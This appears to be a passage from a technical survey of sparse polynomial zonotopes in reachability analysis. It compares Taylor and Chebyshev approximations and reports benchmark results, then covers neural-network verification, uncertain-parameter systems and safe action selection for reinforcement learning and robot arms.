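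The formats differ mainly in how they store the remaining error. A Taylor model uses an interval for each coordinate, which gives an axis-aligned box, while an SPZ uses a zonotope, whose generators can point in any direction. If the dynamics rotate a square error set by 45 degrees in each step, a zonotope rotates with it. An axis-aligned box has to grow by a factor of √2 each time to contain the rotated square, and after one full turn it is 16 times as wide. Taylor-model tools have techniques to limit this growth, so their actual disadvantage is smaller than this example suggests.

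With either format, the usual algorithms approximate the dynamics by a Taylor expansion at a point. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show that the choice of approximation can matter more than the format. They keep SPZs but approximate each non-polynomial function with a Chebyshev polynomial, which fits the function over the whole range of values in the current set.

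Their example is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It is smooth for all real x, but its denominator is zero at the complex numbers ±iπ. Its Taylor series at 0 therefore converges only for |x| < π, and beyond that distance a higher degree makes the approximation worse. The table gives the largest error on [−4, 4], where the sigmoid itself stays between 0 and 1:

| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
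| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1.6 million | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Xie and Alanwar prove that this limits the set width that a Taylor approximation can certify at high degree, and that raising the degree further does not remove the limit. The limit is lower for a steeper sigmoid, because its complex zeros are closer to the real line. Chebyshev polynomials have no such limit, although wider sets need a higher degree.

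For polynomial dynamics, the method has nothing to approximate, so the choice between the two versions makes no difference. Both returned identical results in 280 paired runs on the Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators. For sines, cosines and exponentials, which have no cap, the certifiable width at most doubles.

The gains were also modest for whole systems followed over time. At degree 4, Chebyshev polynomials allowed initial sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as Taylor polynomials did for a pendulum, an oscillator with the damping term x₂/(1 + x₁²) and an oscillator with sigmoid damping. The largest gain was 1.67 times, for a system with a neural-network controller. The paper attributes the limit to its handling of accumulated errors, which it encloses in a box at every step. Even a small gain can determine whether a proof succeeds. For one initial set of the damped oscillator, the Taylor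 version failed at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev version proved the system safe. The Taylor version could match it by splitting, but needed 1.4 to 3 times as many runs.

These proofs apply to a discrete-time model, in which a fixed numerical formula computes each state from the previous one. A proof for the original differential equation would also have to bound the formula's error and the states between steps.

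### CORA in recent competitions

CORA is the MATLAB toolbox from Althoff's group that implements SPZs. The latest results for it come from Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, who compare six tools on seven nonlinear benchmarks and do not rank them. JuliaReach and Ariadne both use Taylor models. The table gives computation times in seconds:

| Benchmark | CORA | JuliaReach | Ariadne |
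|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a planned path | 152 | 32 | no result |
| Chemical reaction, three versions | 151 / 239 / 310 | 25 / 92 / 217 | 111 / 450 / 594 |
| Two coupled Van der Pol oscillators | 571 | 0.4 | no result |
| Enzyme model, small / medium / large initial set | 9.3 / 17 / 248 | 1.1 / 0.7 / 0.9 | 24 / 99 / 299 |
| Predator and prey, with switching | 9.6 | 1.6 | 81 |
| Spacecraft docking | 37 | 61 | no result |
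| Power grid after a fault | 299 | no result | no result |

JuliaReach was faster than CORA on every benchmark that both completed except the spacecraft, and its enclosures were usually tighter. For the enzyme model with the large initial set, the final enclosure of one variable was 0.031 wide in JuliaReach, 0.060 in CORA and 0.21 in Ariadne. On the predator-prey benchmark, the box around CORA's final sets had about 100 times the area of JuliaReach's, although it met the required limit.

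The car benchmark comparison is unfair because JuliaReach solved an easier problem. It does not support disturbances that vary over time, so its developers modelled them as unknown constants. CORA was the only tool to complete the power grid benchmark, which combines differential and algebraic equations.

Part of JuliaReach's lead is recent. The previous edition, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025), lists 911 and 3,810 seconds for JuliaReach on the two harder chemical reactions, against 224 and 321 for CORA. JuliaReach's developers then found better settings and cut their times to 92 and 217 seconds, while CORA's barely changed. Results like these depend heavily on how well each team tunes its tool.

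The benchmark results also do not isolate the effect of SPZs. Geretti and colleagues do not mention SPZs when describing CORA's settings, and for several benchmarks CORA used plain linearisation, which gains little from a curved set format. CORA used a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, the approach SPZs were designed for, on two problems. One was the enzyme model with the large initial set, where linearisation was no longer enough.

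The other was the pair of coupled oscillators, where CORA's developers had to split the initial set into 13 pieces and add two artificial switching surfaces to keep the enclosure from growing out of control. According to the text, CORA could not finish this benchmark in a reasonable time, but the report's table lists 571 seconds. The same sentence appears in the 2025 report beside a time of 526 seconds, so it is probably left over from an earlier edition.

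JuliaReach's settings suggest that non-convex sets were not the deciding factor in these benchmarks. Its Taylor models use high powers of time, but its developers limited them to first-order terms in the initial state in every benchmark, so each model describes a convex set at any given time. JuliaReach still handled the coupled oscillators in 0.4 seconds, so how a tool advances the solution in time can matter more than whether it can represent non-convex sets.

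## How later verification work used it

An SPZ bounds the states that a system can reach and also links each initial state to the states reachable from it, because its dependent factors still refer to the initial set. Most later uses of SPZs depend on this link.

### Extracting part of a reachable set

Suppose that the running example is a reachable set, that α1 and α2 give the position of the initial state within a box, and that β1 covers errors and disturbances. Substituting α1 = 1 and α2 = −1 gives (3, 0) + (1, 0)β1. This segment from (2, 0) to (4, 0) encloses everything reachable from one corner of the box. For a smaller box of initial states, one shortens the range of a factor. If α2 runs only from −1 to −0.5, replacing it with −0.75 + 0.25α2 gives

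(3.25, 2.5) + (2, 0)α1 + (0.25, 0.5)α2 − (1.5, 1.5)α1³ + (0.5, 0.5)α1³α2 + (1, 0)β1

without another run of the reachability algorithm.

Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2019), in *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*, showed when this substitution is valid. Every operation in the algorithm must be dependency-preserving, which means that fixing the factors after the operation gives a set at least as large as fixing them before it. In their example of a failure, the interval [−1, 3] is stored by its end points, so the point 2 is a quarter of −1 plus three quarters of 3. The map 2x² turns the interval into [0, 18], where the same weights give 13.5 instead of the correct value, 8.

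Polytopes stored by their corners lose the link under both addition and quadratic maps. Zonotopes, Taylor models and SPZs keep it under all the operations that the algorithm needs, so extraction works with all three. The extracted set can be looser than one computed afresh, because the algorithm computed its error terms for the whole initial set. In the example, β1 keeps its full range even for a single corner.

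One application is falsification, the search for an initial state that leads to a violation. If the states with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 are unsafe, the whole segment from (2, 0) to (4, 0) is unsafe, so the corner must lead to a violation. If only states with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 are unsafe, part of the segment is safe, so the corner is only a good candidate and a simulation has to check whether it leads to a violation.

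In 2020, Kochdumper and Althoff also used precomputed enclosures to extract non-convex inner approximations, which are sets certain to lie inside the reachable set. Without disturbances, trajectories never merge, so the boundary of the initial set moves to the boundary of the reachable set. Because the enclosure keeps the factors of the initial set, setting one factor to −1 or 1 gives an enclosure of one piece of that boundary. A connected set that contains a reachable state and touches none of these pieces must lie inside the reachable set. One can look for such a set by shrinking the ranges of the factors.

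### Enclosing the output of a neural network

Each neuron in a neural network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function, such as the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) or max(0, x), known as ReLU. To verify a network, one computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs, then checks that this set contains no unsafe outputs.

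SPZs are not closed under these activation functions, so Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, approximate each one with a polynomial. They work through the network layer by layer and do the following for each neuron:

1. Apply the neuron's weights and constant to the current set, which is exact.
2. Use a zonotope enclosure to find bounds l and u on the neuron's input.
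3. Fit a quadratic function g to the activation function on [l, u].
4. Map the set through g.
5. Bound the difference between g and the activation function on [l, u], and add it to the result as an independent term.

If a ReLU neuron's input cannot change sign, the function is either 0 or x, so steps 3 to 5 are unnecessary. Otherwise, one option is to approximate ReLU with the parabola that touches zero at l and passes through (u, u). On [−1, 1] this is 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25. It lies above ReLU by at most 0.25, so the error is in [−0.25, 0]. The linear fit that zonotope methods use, 0.5x + 0.25, has an error in [−0.25, 0.25], which is twice as wide.

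The parabola can be less accurate than a linear fit. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives x₁ + x₂ from the running example. The true range is [2, 18], where ReLU changes nothing, but the zonotope enclosure gives [−2, 18], so the algorithm has to approximate. The parabola is then 0.045(x + 2)², with an error between −0.18 and 3.56, while the linear fit's error stays within ±0.9. Kochdumper and colleagues note that the parabola loses accuracy on lopsided intervals, and suggest trying several fits and keeping the one with the smallest error. For sigmoid and tanh, they usually got better results from a least-squares fit through sample points than from a Taylor expansion.

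The paper compares set formats on small random networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 hidden neurons. Zonotopes and star sets (convex sets with constraints on their factors) did not capture the curved shape of the output set. Taylor models captured some of it but were less precise than SPZs. According to the paper, this is because SPZs store the remaining error in a zonotope and because the least-squares fit is usually more accurate than a Taylor expansion. Only the first reason concerns the set format, since a Taylor model could also use a better fit.

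The method was competitive on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The comparison covers five network-property pairs and uses times for 13 tools from the 2021 and 2022 editions of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers. SPZs with splitting took 0.16 to 0.43 seconds on the competition's hardware. They were the fastest on one pair, while nnenum was two to six times faster on the other four. Five pairs are too few to rank the tools, and the times are weak evidence of how verifiers perform in 2026.

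### Networks that steer a system

SPZs have a clearer advantage when a network controls a system, because the control input depends on the state. For example, suppose a state x starts in [−1, 1] and follows the dynamics x′ = u, where the controller sets u = −x every half second and holds it constant in between. After one update cycle the state is x + 0.5u = 0.5x, so the true range halves to [−0.5, 0.5]. An analysis that treats x and u as independent gives [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten cycles the true range is about ±0.001, while that analysis gives about ±58.

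Kochdumper and colleagues avoid this by writing the state and the network's output with the same dependent factors. In each cycle they enclose the network's output, combine it with the state into one larger set, and run the reachability algorithm with the control input as an extra state that doesn't change. The table gives some of their computation times in seconds:

| Benchmark | Activation | SPZs | Other tools |
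|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | ReLU | 3 | JuliaReach 93, Sherlock 526 |
| TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight | ReLU | 13 | Sherlock 30, JuliaReach 2,040 |
| Airplane, 12 dimensions | ReLU | 7 | JuliaReach 29, Sherlock failed |
| Cruise control | ReLU | 2 | JuliaReach 1, Sherlock 4 |
| Cruise control | tanh | 2 | POLAR 312, Verisig 2.0 1,512, two others failed |
| B5, three dimensions | sigmoid | 2 | POLAR 25, ReachNN\* 31, Verisig 196, Verisig 2.0 1,063 |
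| B2, two dimensions | tanh | failed | POLAR 3, three others failed |

According to the paper, SPZs were significantly faster on all but two benchmarks, but the full results contain at least three exceptions: the two visible in the table and a pendulum benchmark on which all three tools took one second.

The times for the rival tools come from tables their developers had published, so experts chose the settings, but the computers differed. Hardware could explain much of the gap between 13 and 30 seconds on TORA, but hardly the gap between 3 and 93 seconds on the unicycle. The paper attributes JuliaReach's slower times to the dependencies it loses when it encloses Taylor models in zonotopes. That fits the argument for shared factors, but the tools also differ in other ways, and no experiment in the paper removes only the shared factors.

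### Too many terms

Applying a quadratic map in every layer of a network can make the number of generators grow fast. Squaring a neuron's input can turn 50 dependent generators into 1,325, and a second quadratic layer can turn those into 879,800. For ACAS Xu, Kochdumper and colleagues therefore used quadratic fits only in the first two layers and linear fits in the others. They also recommend order reduction after each layer of a deep network.

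The exponents cause a separate problem. Repeated multiplication produces many terms with similar exponents, such as α1α2² and α1α2⁴, which rise and fall together. A zonotope enclosure treats them as unrelated, so the final check can fail even when the SPZ itself is tight. Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications*, merge such terms before taking the enclosure. Their example is the set

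(2, 2) + (1, 2)α1α2⁴ + (−1, 3)α1α2²

In the first coordinate the two terms nearly cancel, and the true range is [1.75, 2.25]. The zonotope enclosure gives [0, 4]. Since α2⁴ and α2² never differ by more than 0.25 on [−1, 1], one can replace the first with the second and add an error term:

(2, 2) + (0, 5)α1α2² + (0.25, 0.5)β1

The zonotope enclosure of this set has the correct range in the first coordinate. It is slightly wider in the second, 2 ± 5.5 instead of 2 ± 5, but its area falls from 20 to 5. The same method improves the bound on the Chebyshev polynomial 4α³ − 3α. Replacing α³ with α adds an error of at most 4 × 0.385 ≈ 1.54, so the enclosure shrinks from [−7, 7] to about [−2.54, 2.54], which is still wider than the true range.

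With many terms, there are many possible merges. Ladner and Althoff represent each term as a node in a graph, connect terms that differ in one exponent, and merge each with the neighbour that causes the smallest error. They tested the method on an image of a handwritten digit and a network with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, which they first replaced with a smaller network with proven error bounds. The task was to prove that small changes to the pixels could not change the classification:

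| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 0.05 s | undecided |
| SPZs without splitting | 0.16 s | undecided |
| SPZs with splitting | 23.22 s | verified |
| SPZs with merged exponents | 0.27 s | verified |

This result is for a single image, so they also tested random networks. For the largest ReLU networks, with ten outputs, merging reduced the volume of the box around the output set to 0.04% of its previous value on average, roughly halving each side in ten dimensions. Splitting still gave much tighter boxes. The box from merging had about 800 times the volume of the one from splitting, or about twice the length per side.

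### Uncertain weights and uncertain parameters

The methods described so far treat the network's weights as fixed numbers. In an analog neural network, which computes with electric currents instead of digital numbers, the weights vary from chip to chip because of small manufacturing differences. Engineers usually study this variation by simulating many randomly varied circuits. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) instead write each weight as a polynomial of degree at most 3 in two physical parameters of the transistors, plus a small term for all other variation. The parameters become dependent factors that all weights share, so the weight matrix is a polynomial zonotope. The algorithm multiplies this matrix by the set of inputs to each layer.

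The analysis took between 1 and 10 seconds per input, while 1,000 circuit simulations took between 14 minutes and 23 hours. Building the neuron circuit model takes another 12 minutes, but only once per circuit design. The enclosures contained 98% to 99.5% of the simulated outputs. They miss some because the parameters follow a normal distribution and the analysis covers only values within three standard deviations, so the proof does not cover every possible chip.

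Covering the full range of variations also leaves few useful guarantees. The convolutional network for handwritten digits had a nominal accuracy of 93%. Verification proved the classification correct for 81% of inputs when variations stayed within one standard deviation, and for 28% within three. Across all four networks, the share proven correct within three standard deviations ranged from 27% to 59%. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues attribute these low shares to the size of the variations, not to the verification method.

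Multiplying a set of matrices by a set of states also solves an older problem in control, which is to find the reachable set of x′ = Ax when some entries of A depend on an unknown constant. The dynamics are linear for each value of the constant, but the reachable set over all values is generally not convex. For example, if a car drives at constant speed v and turns at an unknown constant rate between −π/2 and π/2 radians per second, its possible velocities after one second form a half circle from (0, −v) to (0, v). Any convex set that encloses this half circle also contains the midpoint (0, 0), which would mean the car is standing still.

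*Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2023 conference paper by Luo, Kochdumper and Bak on such systems. The method gives each unknown constant a dependent factor and keeps its identifier through all time steps, so the constant has the same value throughout. If the parameter can change over time, the factor gets a new identifier instead. On two benchmarks, including a nine-dimensional model of a vehicle platoon, the enclosures were tighter than those of earlier methods. The paper also provides a faster optimisation method for SPZs whose exponents are all 0 or 1, although intersection checking is NP-hard even for these.

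### Choosing safe actions

Dependent factors can also stand for decisions. The algorithm then computes the reachable set for all available actions at once, and the formula gives the condition that a safe action must satisfy. Suppose that α1 and α2 in the running example are two control settings and that the states with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 are unsafe. The disturbance β1 can lower the sum by 1, so an action is safe if

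8 + 2α1 + 3α2 + 4α1³α2 − 1 > 3

The action (1, −1) gives 2 on the left and fails. The closest safe action is about (0.93, −0.94), a small correction.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) uses sparse polynomial zonotopes (SPZs) to correct the actions of controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error and have no safety guarantee. To avoid an obstacle, the system only has to stay on the outer side of one of its faces, so the search for the closest safe action must also choose a face. This makes the search a mixed-integer problem, which is NP-hard in general. To save time, the method can enclose the SPZs in zonotopes, which makes the constraints linear but rules out some safe actions. It can also compute reachable sets in advance and extract the part for the current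 state.

In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, the learned driver alone collided in 10 and reached its goal in 95.35%. With the correction, it never collided and reached its goal in 96.25%. Finding the correction took 0.043 seconds on average. The guarantee covers only the next 0.8 seconds and depends on the vehicle model being right and other drivers obeying the traffic rules. Extending it indefinitely requires a backup planner or a plan that always ends in a safe stop.

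The robot-arm planner ARMOUR uses such a stop. *Can't Touch This* (Michaux, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) presents it for arms when the mass of the arm or the object it carries is not exactly known. Each possible motion has one adjustable number per joint, which becomes a dependent factor. Time within each short interval is another factor, so the analysis leaves no gaps between time steps. ARMOUR encloses the space the arm may occupy and the motor torques it may need, both as polynomials in these factors. An optimiser then searches for values of the adjustable numbers that avoid obstacles and respect the torque limits. Because the constraints are polynomials, their derivatives are easy to compute, which speeds up the search.

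Every plan includes a braking manoeuvre, and if ARMOUR finds no new plan within half a second, the arm brakes to a stop. In 100 simulated scenes with a seven-joint arm, ARMOUR reached 92 goals without a crash, and planning took 0.36 seconds on average. CHOMP, an optimisation-based planner without a safety guarantee, reached 87 goals and crashed in the other 13 scenes.

ARMOUR avoided collisions in seven harder scenes, but it stopped before reaching the goal in all of them when its waypoints lay on a straight line to the goal. It completed six when the waypoints came from a planner that searches for a path around obstacles. The safety proof assumes that the controller adjusts the torques continuously, while a real controller holds them constant between updates. Michaux and colleagues leave that gap to future work. A follow-up paper, *Serving Time* (Brei, Michaux and colleagues, 2023), also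 bounds the contact forces on objects that the arm carries without gripping them, such as a glass on a tray.
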